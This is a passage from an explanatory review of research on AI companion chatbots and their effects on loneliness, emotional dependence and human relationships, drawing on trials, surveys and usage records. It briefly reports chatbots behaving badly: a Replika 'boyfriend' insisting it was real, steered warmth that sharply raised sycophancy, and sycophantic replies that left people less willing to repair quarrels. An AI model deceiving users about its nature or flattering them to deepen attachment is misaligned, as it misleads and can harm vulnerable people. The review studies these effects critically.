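De Freitas and colleagues did deal with some other explanations. Asking people about loneliness before the chat might prompt them to report an improvement, so another experiment asked 713 people only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion still scored lower for loneliness, at 25.6 against 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot. According to the abstract of a later version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, distraction and disclosing personal things do not explain the effect on their own.

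### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether such relief accumulates. Their trial, published in 2026, involved 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the trial compared three groups over two weeks. One group chatted daily with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had built to behave like an ideal supportive friend. Another texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All of them used the messaging app Discord and completed the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15.

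Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who talked to Sam did no better than those who wrote a sentence a day. The students who talked to Sam did report fewer negative feelings than the journal writers, but positive mood and perceived isolation followed the same pattern as loneliness, according to Metko's summary of the study in the newsletter BrainPost.

Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that both chat groups averaged eight to ten messages a day and that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so effort and warmth don't explain the difference. The students, however, expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. The researchers also suggest that a message from a busy student in exam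 season shows that the sender has made time, which a message from an always-available chatbot can't show. A fellow student can also invite someone out or introduce them to other people.

Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, offers a related explanation in Osmonbekov (2026), *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Commenting on other researchers' data, he argues that a chatbot doesn't give people the sense that another person knows them, and so creates no meaningful connection. This is compatible with the high scores for feeling heard, because a single good reply can make someone feel heard, while being known presumably takes longer and requires another person. In the 15-minute experiment, people who wrongly believed that Jessie was human did improve slightly more than those who knew the truth, by 10 points compared with 7. But only 37% of the people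 meant to think Jessie was human believed it, and a 3-point difference between such small groups could easily be chance.

The UBC trial gave the human partners some advantages. They were potential friends on the same campus, and the pairs met briefly in person before they started texting. De Freitas also points out that it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Sam was more restrained than many commercial companions. Freeland Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, notes that Sam was instructed not to press students for personal disclosures, whereas a Replika "boyfriend" sometimes insisted that it was real and offered to introduce the user to its mother.

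None of this explains why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal. One possible reason is that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Another is that each group had only about 100 people, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), a thesis on the same experiment, calls the result "initial evidence". But other trials had similar results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games among 183 people and found no overall benefit over three weeks. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues found no improvement in social health.

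### Months of use

Trials seldom last long enough to show what happens to people who use chatbots for company over many months. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, instead surveyed the same group of more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year. This let them test whether lonelier people later used chatbots more for company, and whether people who used them more later became lonelier.

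The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes research whose results depended on the measure used. With a single question about emotional isolation, researchers found that isolated people turned to chatbots more, and that people who increased their social use of chatbots felt more isolated four months later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found that less connected people later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

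Elizabeth Dunn, who was also the senior researcher on the UBC trial, thinks chatbot use is more likely to affect passing feelings of isolation than people's settled view of their social lives. That is plausible, but the link could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and when researchers try several measures, one may show a link by luck. Something else could also increase both chatbot use and isolation. The researchers accounted for major events such as break-ups and house moves, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), but a slowly deepening depression might still make someone withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more. The study gives good evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots, but weaker evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

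Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) tested the second claim more directly with an experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked half of a sample of French adults (12,365 people in total, according to Osmonbekov) to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half went on as usual. Those who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others, and they ate more dinners alone, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

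This is the strongest evidence that regular use can do harm, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and registered their analysis in advance. Their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, predicted that talking to AI might either help people put their worries into words and cope with them, or keep them dwelling on their problems. The results fit the second prediction better. In the plan, the researchers expected that with 8,000 people completing the trial, they could detect a change of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically reliable rise in loneliness could still be too small for most people to notice.

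AI may affect loneliness even when people use it mainly for other things. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with software blocking access. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment.

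Zhao and colleagues suggest that people without AI asked one another for help and spent more time socialising. But participants knew they were giving up AI, and all had agreed in advance to do so for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone strongly attached to a chatbot. The experiment provides little evidence about companionship, but it weakens the assumption that loneliness among AI users comes from their emotional conversations.

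### Why the results differ

The Jessie and Sam experiments seem to conflict largely because they measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt as soon as they stopped chatting, while the UBC researchers asked after two weeks. Their comparisons with journaling can therefore both be right. De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did, while the UBC researchers found no advantage for Sam over journaling at the end of the two weeks.

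The results of a six-week trial are harder to explain this way. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell among all the students during the semester, but faster among those with a well-being app, who used it on about three and a half days a week. This suggests that some AI products can have lasting effects, at least when they aim to improve well-being and not simply to provide company. The results for Sam therefore may not apply to every chatbot.

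The comparison condition matters as much as the timing. A chatbot is more likely to look good compared with 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier, than compared with a new acquaintance. The French trial has a different problem, because its AI group started both talking to AI and thinking about their personal lives every day, while the control group did neither. If dwelling on problems made them lonelier, a daily diary might have done the same. A third group that kept a diary, like the one in the UBC trial, would have helped show how much of the harm came from AI.

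People who download a companion app have usually chosen it, whereas the participants in these experiments mostly talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Someone who finds the idea silly may gain little from it, so trials could underestimate the benefit to willing users. De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly a fifth of Replika's app store reviews mentioned loneliness and that 89% of those reviews were positive. But people who feel let down by an app may delete it without leaving a review. Folk and Dunn studied people who used chatbots by choice, and their results were less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained companionship on Character.AI to lower well-being, and time with other people accounts for part of that link.

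### When there is nobody to text

The UBC researchers gave each student in the human group a partner who had agreed to reply. Many lonely people have nobody like that. Freeland Fisher argues that human contact did better in the trial partly because the researchers had arranged it, which institutions outside the laboratory seldom do. For someone upset at two in the morning, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation.

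Dunn accepts a version of this argument and compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and nothing else is available. She also thinks AI companions might be more useful to isolated older people than to students surrounded by potential friends. Osmonbekov mentions an encouraging New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone used an Amazon voice assistant and became slightly less lonely over three months. But one of them used the device to video-call a niece, so contact with other people may explain some of the change. Loneliness can also fall during a study for other reasons, as it did in the week-long experiment among people who only answered questions.

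Other evidence suggests that isolated people may be most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. This doesn't prove that the companions caused the lower well-being, because people in distress are more likely to look for support. Dunn thinks the effect of chatbots on severely lonely people is unknown and urgent to study, since companies are already offering chatbots as a remedy.

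Freeland Fisher proposes arranging more human contact. In the UBC trial, 33% of the students with a human partner kept in touch afterwards, compared with 14% of those with Sam, and 37% had exchanged contact details. Universities and employers could pair willing strangers in the same way at little cost. This would do less for people who are housebound or too anxious to text a stranger. For them, a chatbot may still be worth having even if it helps only for an evening.

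## Does use turn into emotional dependence?

A month of daily conversation doesn't seem to make most people emotionally dependent on a chatbot. But a British trial that varied how hard the chatbot tried to build a bond found that such use can leave people sadder about losing the chatbot, even though they enjoy it less than they did at first. An American trial found that the people who chose to use ChatGPT most also reported the most dependence on it, but it couldn't establish which came first. Both trials lasted four weeks, which is too short to show whether these early signs grow into a lasting problem.

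### Liking, wanting and heavy use

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two normally rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and then barely enjoy it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would be this kind of wanting, in which a person keeps needing the conversations even though they bring little benefit or do harm.

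By this definition, many devoted users are not dependent. Someone who chats for two hours every evening, enjoys it and could easily stop is a heavy user but not dependent. Someone who would grieve if the chatbot disappeared is attached to it, but distress at separation is a normal part of attachment. People also feel it about spouses and friends who do them good.

Questionnaires don't always distinguish dependence from frequent use or attachment. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) tries to separate dependence from use by measuring each on its own. Its dependence score averages participants' agreement with four statements. Two of these, about finding it difficult to stop and being unable to manage one's emotions without AI, describe dependence fairly well. The third, about feeling unsettled when the usual app is unavailable,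 could equally describe attachment. Someone could agree with the fourth, about relying on AI to calm down when upset, simply because they find that it helps.

### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from AI), wanted to know whether relationship-seeking behaviour by chatbots makes liking and wanting diverge. They used a steering vector to make chatbots that were meant to differ in warmth and as little else as possible.

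A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers to produce the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the model's own at a chosen layer to push its replies in a particular direction. Kirk and colleagues had AI models write thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply tried to build a relationship and the other avoided doing so. They then used these pairs to train a vector that made the first kind of reply more likely when added and the second kind more likely when subtracted.

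The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly released model from Meta, and varied the vector's strength. At +1 they added the whole vector, and the model was at its warmest and most relationship-seeking. At −1 they subtracted it, and the model became formal and impersonal. At 0 the model behaved as usual. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that perceived warmth rose steadily with the setting while the replies stayed coherent.

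The researchers steered the model instead of giving it written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can undo instructions. In simulated conversations where a user asked for a change of manner halfway through, models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model (setting 0) was also easy to sway, so the main analysis compares the warm settings (+0.5 and +1) with the cold ones (−0.5 and −1) instead of with 0.

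The dial changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In tests over a slightly wider range, from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the trial's apparent effects of warmth may therefore come from the chatbot's tendency to agree with people.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

The main study recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. The study randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to conversations about either personal matters or British policy, and to a chatbot that either could or could not draw on summaries of earlier chats. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

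Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and, on Fridays, answered questions about attachment. The table shows how much higher the warm chatbots scored than the cold ones on 100-point scales.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not statistically significant) |
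| Sadness that the conversations had finished | 6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |

The warm chatbots' lead in engagement shrank over time, which the average doesn't show. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. People tired of the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, and got used to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19.

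Sadness at the end of the week, the trial's measure of separation distress, rose instead, by about two points a week across all the groups and faster with warmer models. The researchers were looking for this divergence between liking and wanting. Participants also felt less understood each week, and the decline was faster with the warmer models, although people still felt more understood by them than by the cold ones. This counts against an innocent explanation the researchers considered, that excitement was fading while the bond deepened, as in a good marriage. One would expect people in a healthy relationship to feel better understood over time.

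The rise in sadness is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it came in the last week. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were "finished this week". For the first three weeks that meant a weekend's break, but in the fourth it meant losing the chatbot for good. The jump may show only that people interpreted the question differently. The comparison between warm and cold chatbots is stronger evidence, since both groups faced the same ending. But sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, because wanting is a drive to do something.

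The goodbye test came closer to measuring behaviour. After everything else was done, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. The pay was fixed, so staying took time and earned them nothing extra. 44% stayed to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness (66 points) than those who left (36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies a rate of roughly 28% there. The difference suggests that more than politeness was involved, but participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, and people willing to turn up every weekday for a month may be more inclined to finish what they start.

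Warmth had a less clear effect on goodbyes. People were most likely to say goodbye to moderately warm chatbots, but the rate was also raised for the coldest, so warm and cold chatbots didn't differ significantly overall. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings, possibly because some had hoped for a kind reply.

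Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. When the researchers placed other companies' models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored +0.28, closer to the peak than to neutral.

Memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but they didn't like it any better, and most measures of attachment hardly changed. This counts against the idea that memory is one of the main things that make people attached to a chatbot, at least in the first month. Participants even felt that warm chatbots without memory remembered more than cold ones did.

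### What the month did for people

The warm chatbots improved people's mood slightly more than the cold ones did right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. To look for lasting benefits, Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error were narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects, whether beneficial or harmful.

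The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. The personal group was no worse off than people in the single-session study, while the policy group was somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm, but that people missed a benefit they could have gained from other conversations. This interpretation is tentative because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

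A month with a warm chatbot also changed what people believed about AI. Compared with people who had cold chatbots, they rated AI assistants 11 points higher for *seeming* conscious and about 5 points higher for actually being conscious and having feelings. A single session had no detectable effect on the belief that AI is actually conscious and has feelings. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, but repeated use may push people slightly towards believing that a chatbot has feelings. If Shevlin is right, people who sincerely believe this are more likely to put the chatbot ahead of human friends.

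### One more person in every 23

Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted separate trend lines to each participant's liking and wanting. Both lines rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign that dependence may be forming.

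This pattern was more common with warm chatbots. The researchers expressed the difference as a *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology that gives how many people must be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be affected. They put it at 23, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The calculation can be followed with an assumed figure for the cold group. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 21% of people with cold chatbots showed the pattern:

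1. The odds in the cold group are the share with the pattern divided by the share without it, or 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266.
2. The odds ratio says how many times higher the odds are in the warm group, so they are 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
3. Converting these odds back into a proportion gives 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%.
4. The two proportions differ by 4.4 percentage points, and the reciprocal of that difference, 1 ÷ 0.044, is about 23.

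The number needed to harm depends heavily on how common the pattern was in the cold group. If only 5% of that group had shown it, the same odds ratio would give a number of about 76, so the figure of 23 can't be applied to other groups, such as all ChatGPT users. It also compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't show how people would have fared with no chatbot. The combination closest to what a companion app offers is a warm chatbot and emotional conversations. For people who had both, compared with those who had neither, the number needed to harm was 11.

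"Harm" is a strong word for what these people experienced. The classification used only the direction of each line, regardless of how steep it was, so someone whose enjoyment dipped slightly and who felt a little sad on the last Friday could count as showing signs of dependence. No one diagnosed the participants with anything. Since the researchers set the timetable and paid people to keep to it, the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have found it hard to stop.

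### Heavy use of ChatGPT

The American trial let people use the chatbot as much as they liked, so it gives a better view of heavy use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers gave 981 adults ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, some talked to a voice with an engaging personality, and some talked to a more distant, professional voice. In each group, a third had personal topics to discuss, a third had practical ones such as budgeting, and a third could talk about anything. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

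The first version of the results, published in March 2025, reported that people who used either voice felt less lonely and dependent than those who typed, once the researchers adjusted for time spent. But participants chose how long to talk after they knew their assigned condition, so adjusting for time meant the groups compared were no longer formed by chance alone. The later version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

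In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), most participants did little more than the required five minutes, but a few went far beyond it, and the heaviest users reported growing dependence and less contact with other people. Across the whole sample, the relationship was modest. Time spent had a correlation of −0.22 with change in social contact, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

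It isn't clear what caused what. People who began with less social contact went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, so some of the heavy users were already more isolated. Fang herself asked in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness. The study had no group without a chatbot to help answer this. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently. The researchers also first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any earlier change.

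Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot increased attachment, whereas Fang and colleagues found that an engaging one had no effect on dependence. Differences between the trials may partly explain this. Kirk and colleagues had more people in each comparison and a stronger way of changing the chatbot. Fang and colleagues gave ChatGPT its personalities through written instructions. When Kirk and colleagues used written instructions to set the warmth of GPT-4o, they changed its behaviour only a third as much as the steering vector did. The typed version of ChatGPT also showed signs of emotional engagement more often than the engaging voice did, so it wasn't a cold alternative. Both trials measured loneliness and social contact, and neither found that a warmer manner made a difference to them.

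### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT's records

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use. To protect privacy, they had an AI model answer set questions about more than 3 million conversations, such as whether the user was seeking support or ChatGPT had used a pet name. They then examined about 6,000 of the heaviest users of its voice mode. Even most of these people rarely or never had conversations that showed a given emotional sign. Only the top tenth had such conversations regularly, and a small number of users showed these signs in more than half of their conversations.

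Over periods of up to three months, the share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group. If emotional use normally led to more emotional use, rises should have been more common. However, these people were already heavy users when the study began, so any escalation may have happened earlier. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the rises were a response to ChatGPT or to something else in the users' lives, such as a divorce.

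Records of ordinary use can be misleading about cause and effect. In the records, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But in the trial, Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to speak or type and found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional use. It seems that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. Similarly, people prone to dependence may choose heavy use.

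OpenAI had an interest in the outcome of both studies, and its employees worked on them. That is a reason to want independent replication, although the results were hardly favorable to the company.

### How many people are dependent?

Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how many users become emotionally dependent, because researchers don't agree on what to count. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) mentions a study of 1,000 users in which 76% showed "light to moderate dependence" on the questionnaire it used. A share that high probably includes a good deal of ordinary use. The questionnaire for older adults has no cutoff score for dependence.

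The questionnaires are also based on different ideas. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, describes one study that drew on a theory of love as intimacy, passion and commitment, and another that treated dependence as a behavioural addiction. As the title suggests, some of what researchers call dependence may be delegation, as when someone lets a chatbot write all their emails. The reliance score in the British trial partly reflected whether people had used information from the chatbot, which is what most people use chatbots for.

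### Teenagers

Both large trials excluded people under 18, so the evidence on adolescents comes from surveys and from what they write online. The most useful finding comes from a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time, described in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026). Those who were more anxious or depressed at first were more likely to become dependent on AI later, but dependence did not predict a later decline in mental health. This makes it more likely that distress leads to dependence than the reverse, though long-term evidence on adolescents is especially limited, according to the review.

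Other studies are consistent with this but add little evidence. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (2026) found that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. A teenager whose family belittles them might well prefer a chatbot that is patient and always answers. But the study surveyed participants only once and didn't measure loneliness or whether they used AI for emotional support, so this explanation is a guess. According to PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?*, students who turned to chatbots for social support tended to do so when they felt lonely or low. Seeing the chatbot as a friend did not significantly predict use, which suggests that they used it to cope rather than for a relationship.

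The scoping review on mental health harms cites an analysis of forum posts in which some teenagers describe relying too much on Character.AI. The analysis found symptoms of a harmful relationship with the app. Like the posts about losing a chatbot, these posts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Adolescents may be more at risk than adults, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) compared 18- to 24-year-olds with people aged 48 to 54. The younger group used chatbots more often and found them more comforting, and they were also lonelier and more anxious about being abandoned or unloved. Lonelier participants were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than people, but only in the younger group, and that age difference was statistically marginal. The study didn't include anyone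 as young as 14, though it is reasonable to worry that the pattern is stronger still at that age.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Some accounts of this research use the language of addiction. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's work, Gausen said that people in the British trial "actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". The summary published with the talk calls such relationships addictive. But participants only said how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, and the trial didn't record whether they did.

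Several findings count against the comparison with drugs. Severe addiction means carrying on despite serious harm, and the British trial found no measurable harm to health from warm chatbots. Larger doses of a drug also tend to produce more dependence, whereas the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. This second contrast is weaker evidence, because the warmth setting changed the chatbot's manner and not how much people used it, and too much warmth may make a chatbot less appealing without making it less addictive. People also seem able to stop. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, only 22% of those with a companion chatbot carried on using it after the study ended, compared with 62% of those with word games.

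Most of this evidence comes from people who used a chatbot because researchers asked them to. A small group of users who can't stop would barely affect these averages. Similarly, a month-long trial of moderate drinking in the general population would probably find little harm, because most people who drink alcohol aren't addicted to it. The heaviest ChatGPT users and the teenagers on the Character.AI forums are most likely to include people who can't stop using a chatbot, but neither the trials nor the records followed them for long enough to show whether they do.

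For most users, two other explanations fit better. One is coping, in which people are already distressed and a chatbot is one of several things they might turn to. This fits the Chinese study and the finding that isolated people used ChatGPT more. The other is displacement, which Kirk and colleagues prefer to addiction as an explanation of their results. In this explanation, a chatbot does harm mainly by taking time from something better, so even a mild habit could be harmful if it replaced something valuable. Similarly, Fang says in AI Frontiers that people who spend too long on games or social media are usually still dealing with other people, while someone talking to a chatbot is not.

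## What happens to users' relationships with other people?

Heavy users of AI companions tend to spend a little less time with other people, but nobody has shown that the companions cause this. A three-week trial of Replika found no overall change in people's social lives. Some young adults say an AI partner taught them to talk about their feelings, others say it made human partners disappointing, and a few say both.

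### Three possible effects

Researchers and philosophers have proposed three main ways in which a chatbot could affect a user's dealings with other people:

- *Displacement.* Time with the chatbot replaces time with people. Heavy use doesn't prove this, since an hour with a chatbot might replace an hour of television. Better evidence would be that people see others less after they start using a companion, or more after they stop.
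- *Loss of social skill.* Shevlin worries that users will get used to conversations in which nobody challenges their views and they needn't consider what the other party wants to talk about. If so, they should become worse at listening, compromising or apologising, preferably in the judgement of someone other than themselves.
- *Practice.* A clumsy remark to a chatbot costs nothing, so a shy person can rehearse. The benefit would have to show up with people, because someone who talks more easily to a chatbot but no more easily at a party hasn't gained much.

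All three could be true at once. Someone might go out less often and be better company when they do.

### Time with other people

In *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how freely they confided in them. The second survey also asked how much time people had spent with others in person on an average day in the past week, with six answers ranging from under 10 minutes to over three hours.

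People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and were more likely to use them for companionship. In the second survey, people spent less time with others if they used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided in them more. People who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

These links were weak. Users one standard deviation above average for intensity of use were about 0.17 standard deviations below average for time with people. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for anyone to notice. The estimates don't support the abstract's claim that reduced contact "mainly" explains the link between chatbot use and low well-being.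 After accounting for time with people, a link of about 0.06 remained, roughly three times as large as the part explained by reduced contact. The remaining link was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

The study also can't show that chatbots reduced anyone's social time, because the researchers asked about social time only once, in the same survey that measured well-being and current chatbot use. Someone who had moved to a new city and knew nobody would give the same answers whether they stayed home because of the chatbot or used it for company because they were already alone. Depression could also lead people both to stay in and to use chatbots more.

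The high drop-out rate adds to the uncertainty. About 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start, had used chatbots less intensively and were more often single. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for any they hadn't measured.

Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. When Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks, in-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations more than among people who gave them up for a day. The difference between the groups in how many people they dealt with each day grew over the two weeks, while working hours stayed about the same. But 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

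When the two-week group described their social lives, 42% of the answers mentioned little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Giving up AI reduced loneliness about as much for light users as for heavy ones. If AI did harm mainly by taking up time, heavy users would probably have benefited more, so it may instead do harm by removing small reasons to talk to someone.

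These participants mostly used AI for work and information. The French trial of daily personal conversations came closer to companionship, and people in its AI group ate more dinners alone. The two experiments make displacement plausible, but neither tested a companion that people had chosen as a friend or lover.

Guingrich and Graziano did test a companion app, but they also chose the participants' activity for them. They randomly assigned 183 people either to text with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with 18 questions on topics such as friendship, family and belonging. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard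 deviations or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

The Replika users reported wanting company more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three. This could mean that chatting gave them a taste for conversation, which would count against displacement, or that it left them unsatisfied. They were also less likely to continue after the trial, so the games were more habit-forming, at least among people who hadn't sought a companion.

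The researchers found a clearer pattern within the Replika group. People who most wanted company at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and people who saw it as humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. The effects they reported were also more positive, although the researchers describe the pattern in the abstract as a possible cause for concern. Their social health scores showed no such pattern. The link is therefore between two opinions about Replika, and people who enjoyed using it may have rated it highly on both.

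De Freitas suggests, based on a similar finding, that a chatbot must seem humanlike before it can affect how people deal with one another. That may be true of practice, but displacement doesn't seem to require it. People can stop asking a colleague for help because ChatGPT is quicker, even if it doesn't seem humanlike to them.

### Practice and bad habits

Most of the evidence on social skills comes from users' own accounts. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had a romantic relationship with a chatbot in early adulthood. One 21-year-old called her Replika "a trial run" for human relationships. Its pep talks gave her confidence as she started college, and she credits it with friendships she would otherwise have felt too awkward to begin. A 20-year-old learned to say so when she was upset instead of exploding later.

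A Character.AI user, also 21, grew up in a family that lashed out when frustrated. She said her companion's questions taught her to pause and work out what she was feeling, but that after so much validation she found it hard to comfort anyone else. Both changes make sense if chatbots give users plenty of practice at describing their own feelings but very little at attending to another person's, which friendship also needs.

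An agreeable chatbot may also make people worse at ending quarrels. Chen and Hiniker cite an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which one interaction with a sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict. This is more direct evidence than an interview can provide, but it doesn't show that people who were less willing to apologise at the time had lost the ability to do so.

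Users might also lose some of their politeness or empathy towards other people. Shevlin compares this possibility to Kant's view that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. A study of Siri and Alexa found no significant link between politeness to digital assistants and politeness to other adults. Shevlin thinks this provides limited reassurance, because people are much more attached to companion chatbots than to voice assistants.

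Rehearsal may be most useful to people who find ordinary conversation a strain. Gill, in *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, a policy paper on boys and young men, cites studies in which users with autism or ADHD prepared for stressful encounters by talking to a chatbot. But few people with established AI partners seem to think of them as practice. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), which analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for such people, classified only one or two posts (0.1%) that way. Practice was much more common among the American teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey, but it is unknown whether they then talked more easily to other people.

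### AI partners and human partners

Some people have a human partner and an AI partner at the same time. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, and 15% said they often chatted with an AI that acted as a committed romantic partner. This figure may be too high because the participants came from online survey panels. *Secret Soulmates* also cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

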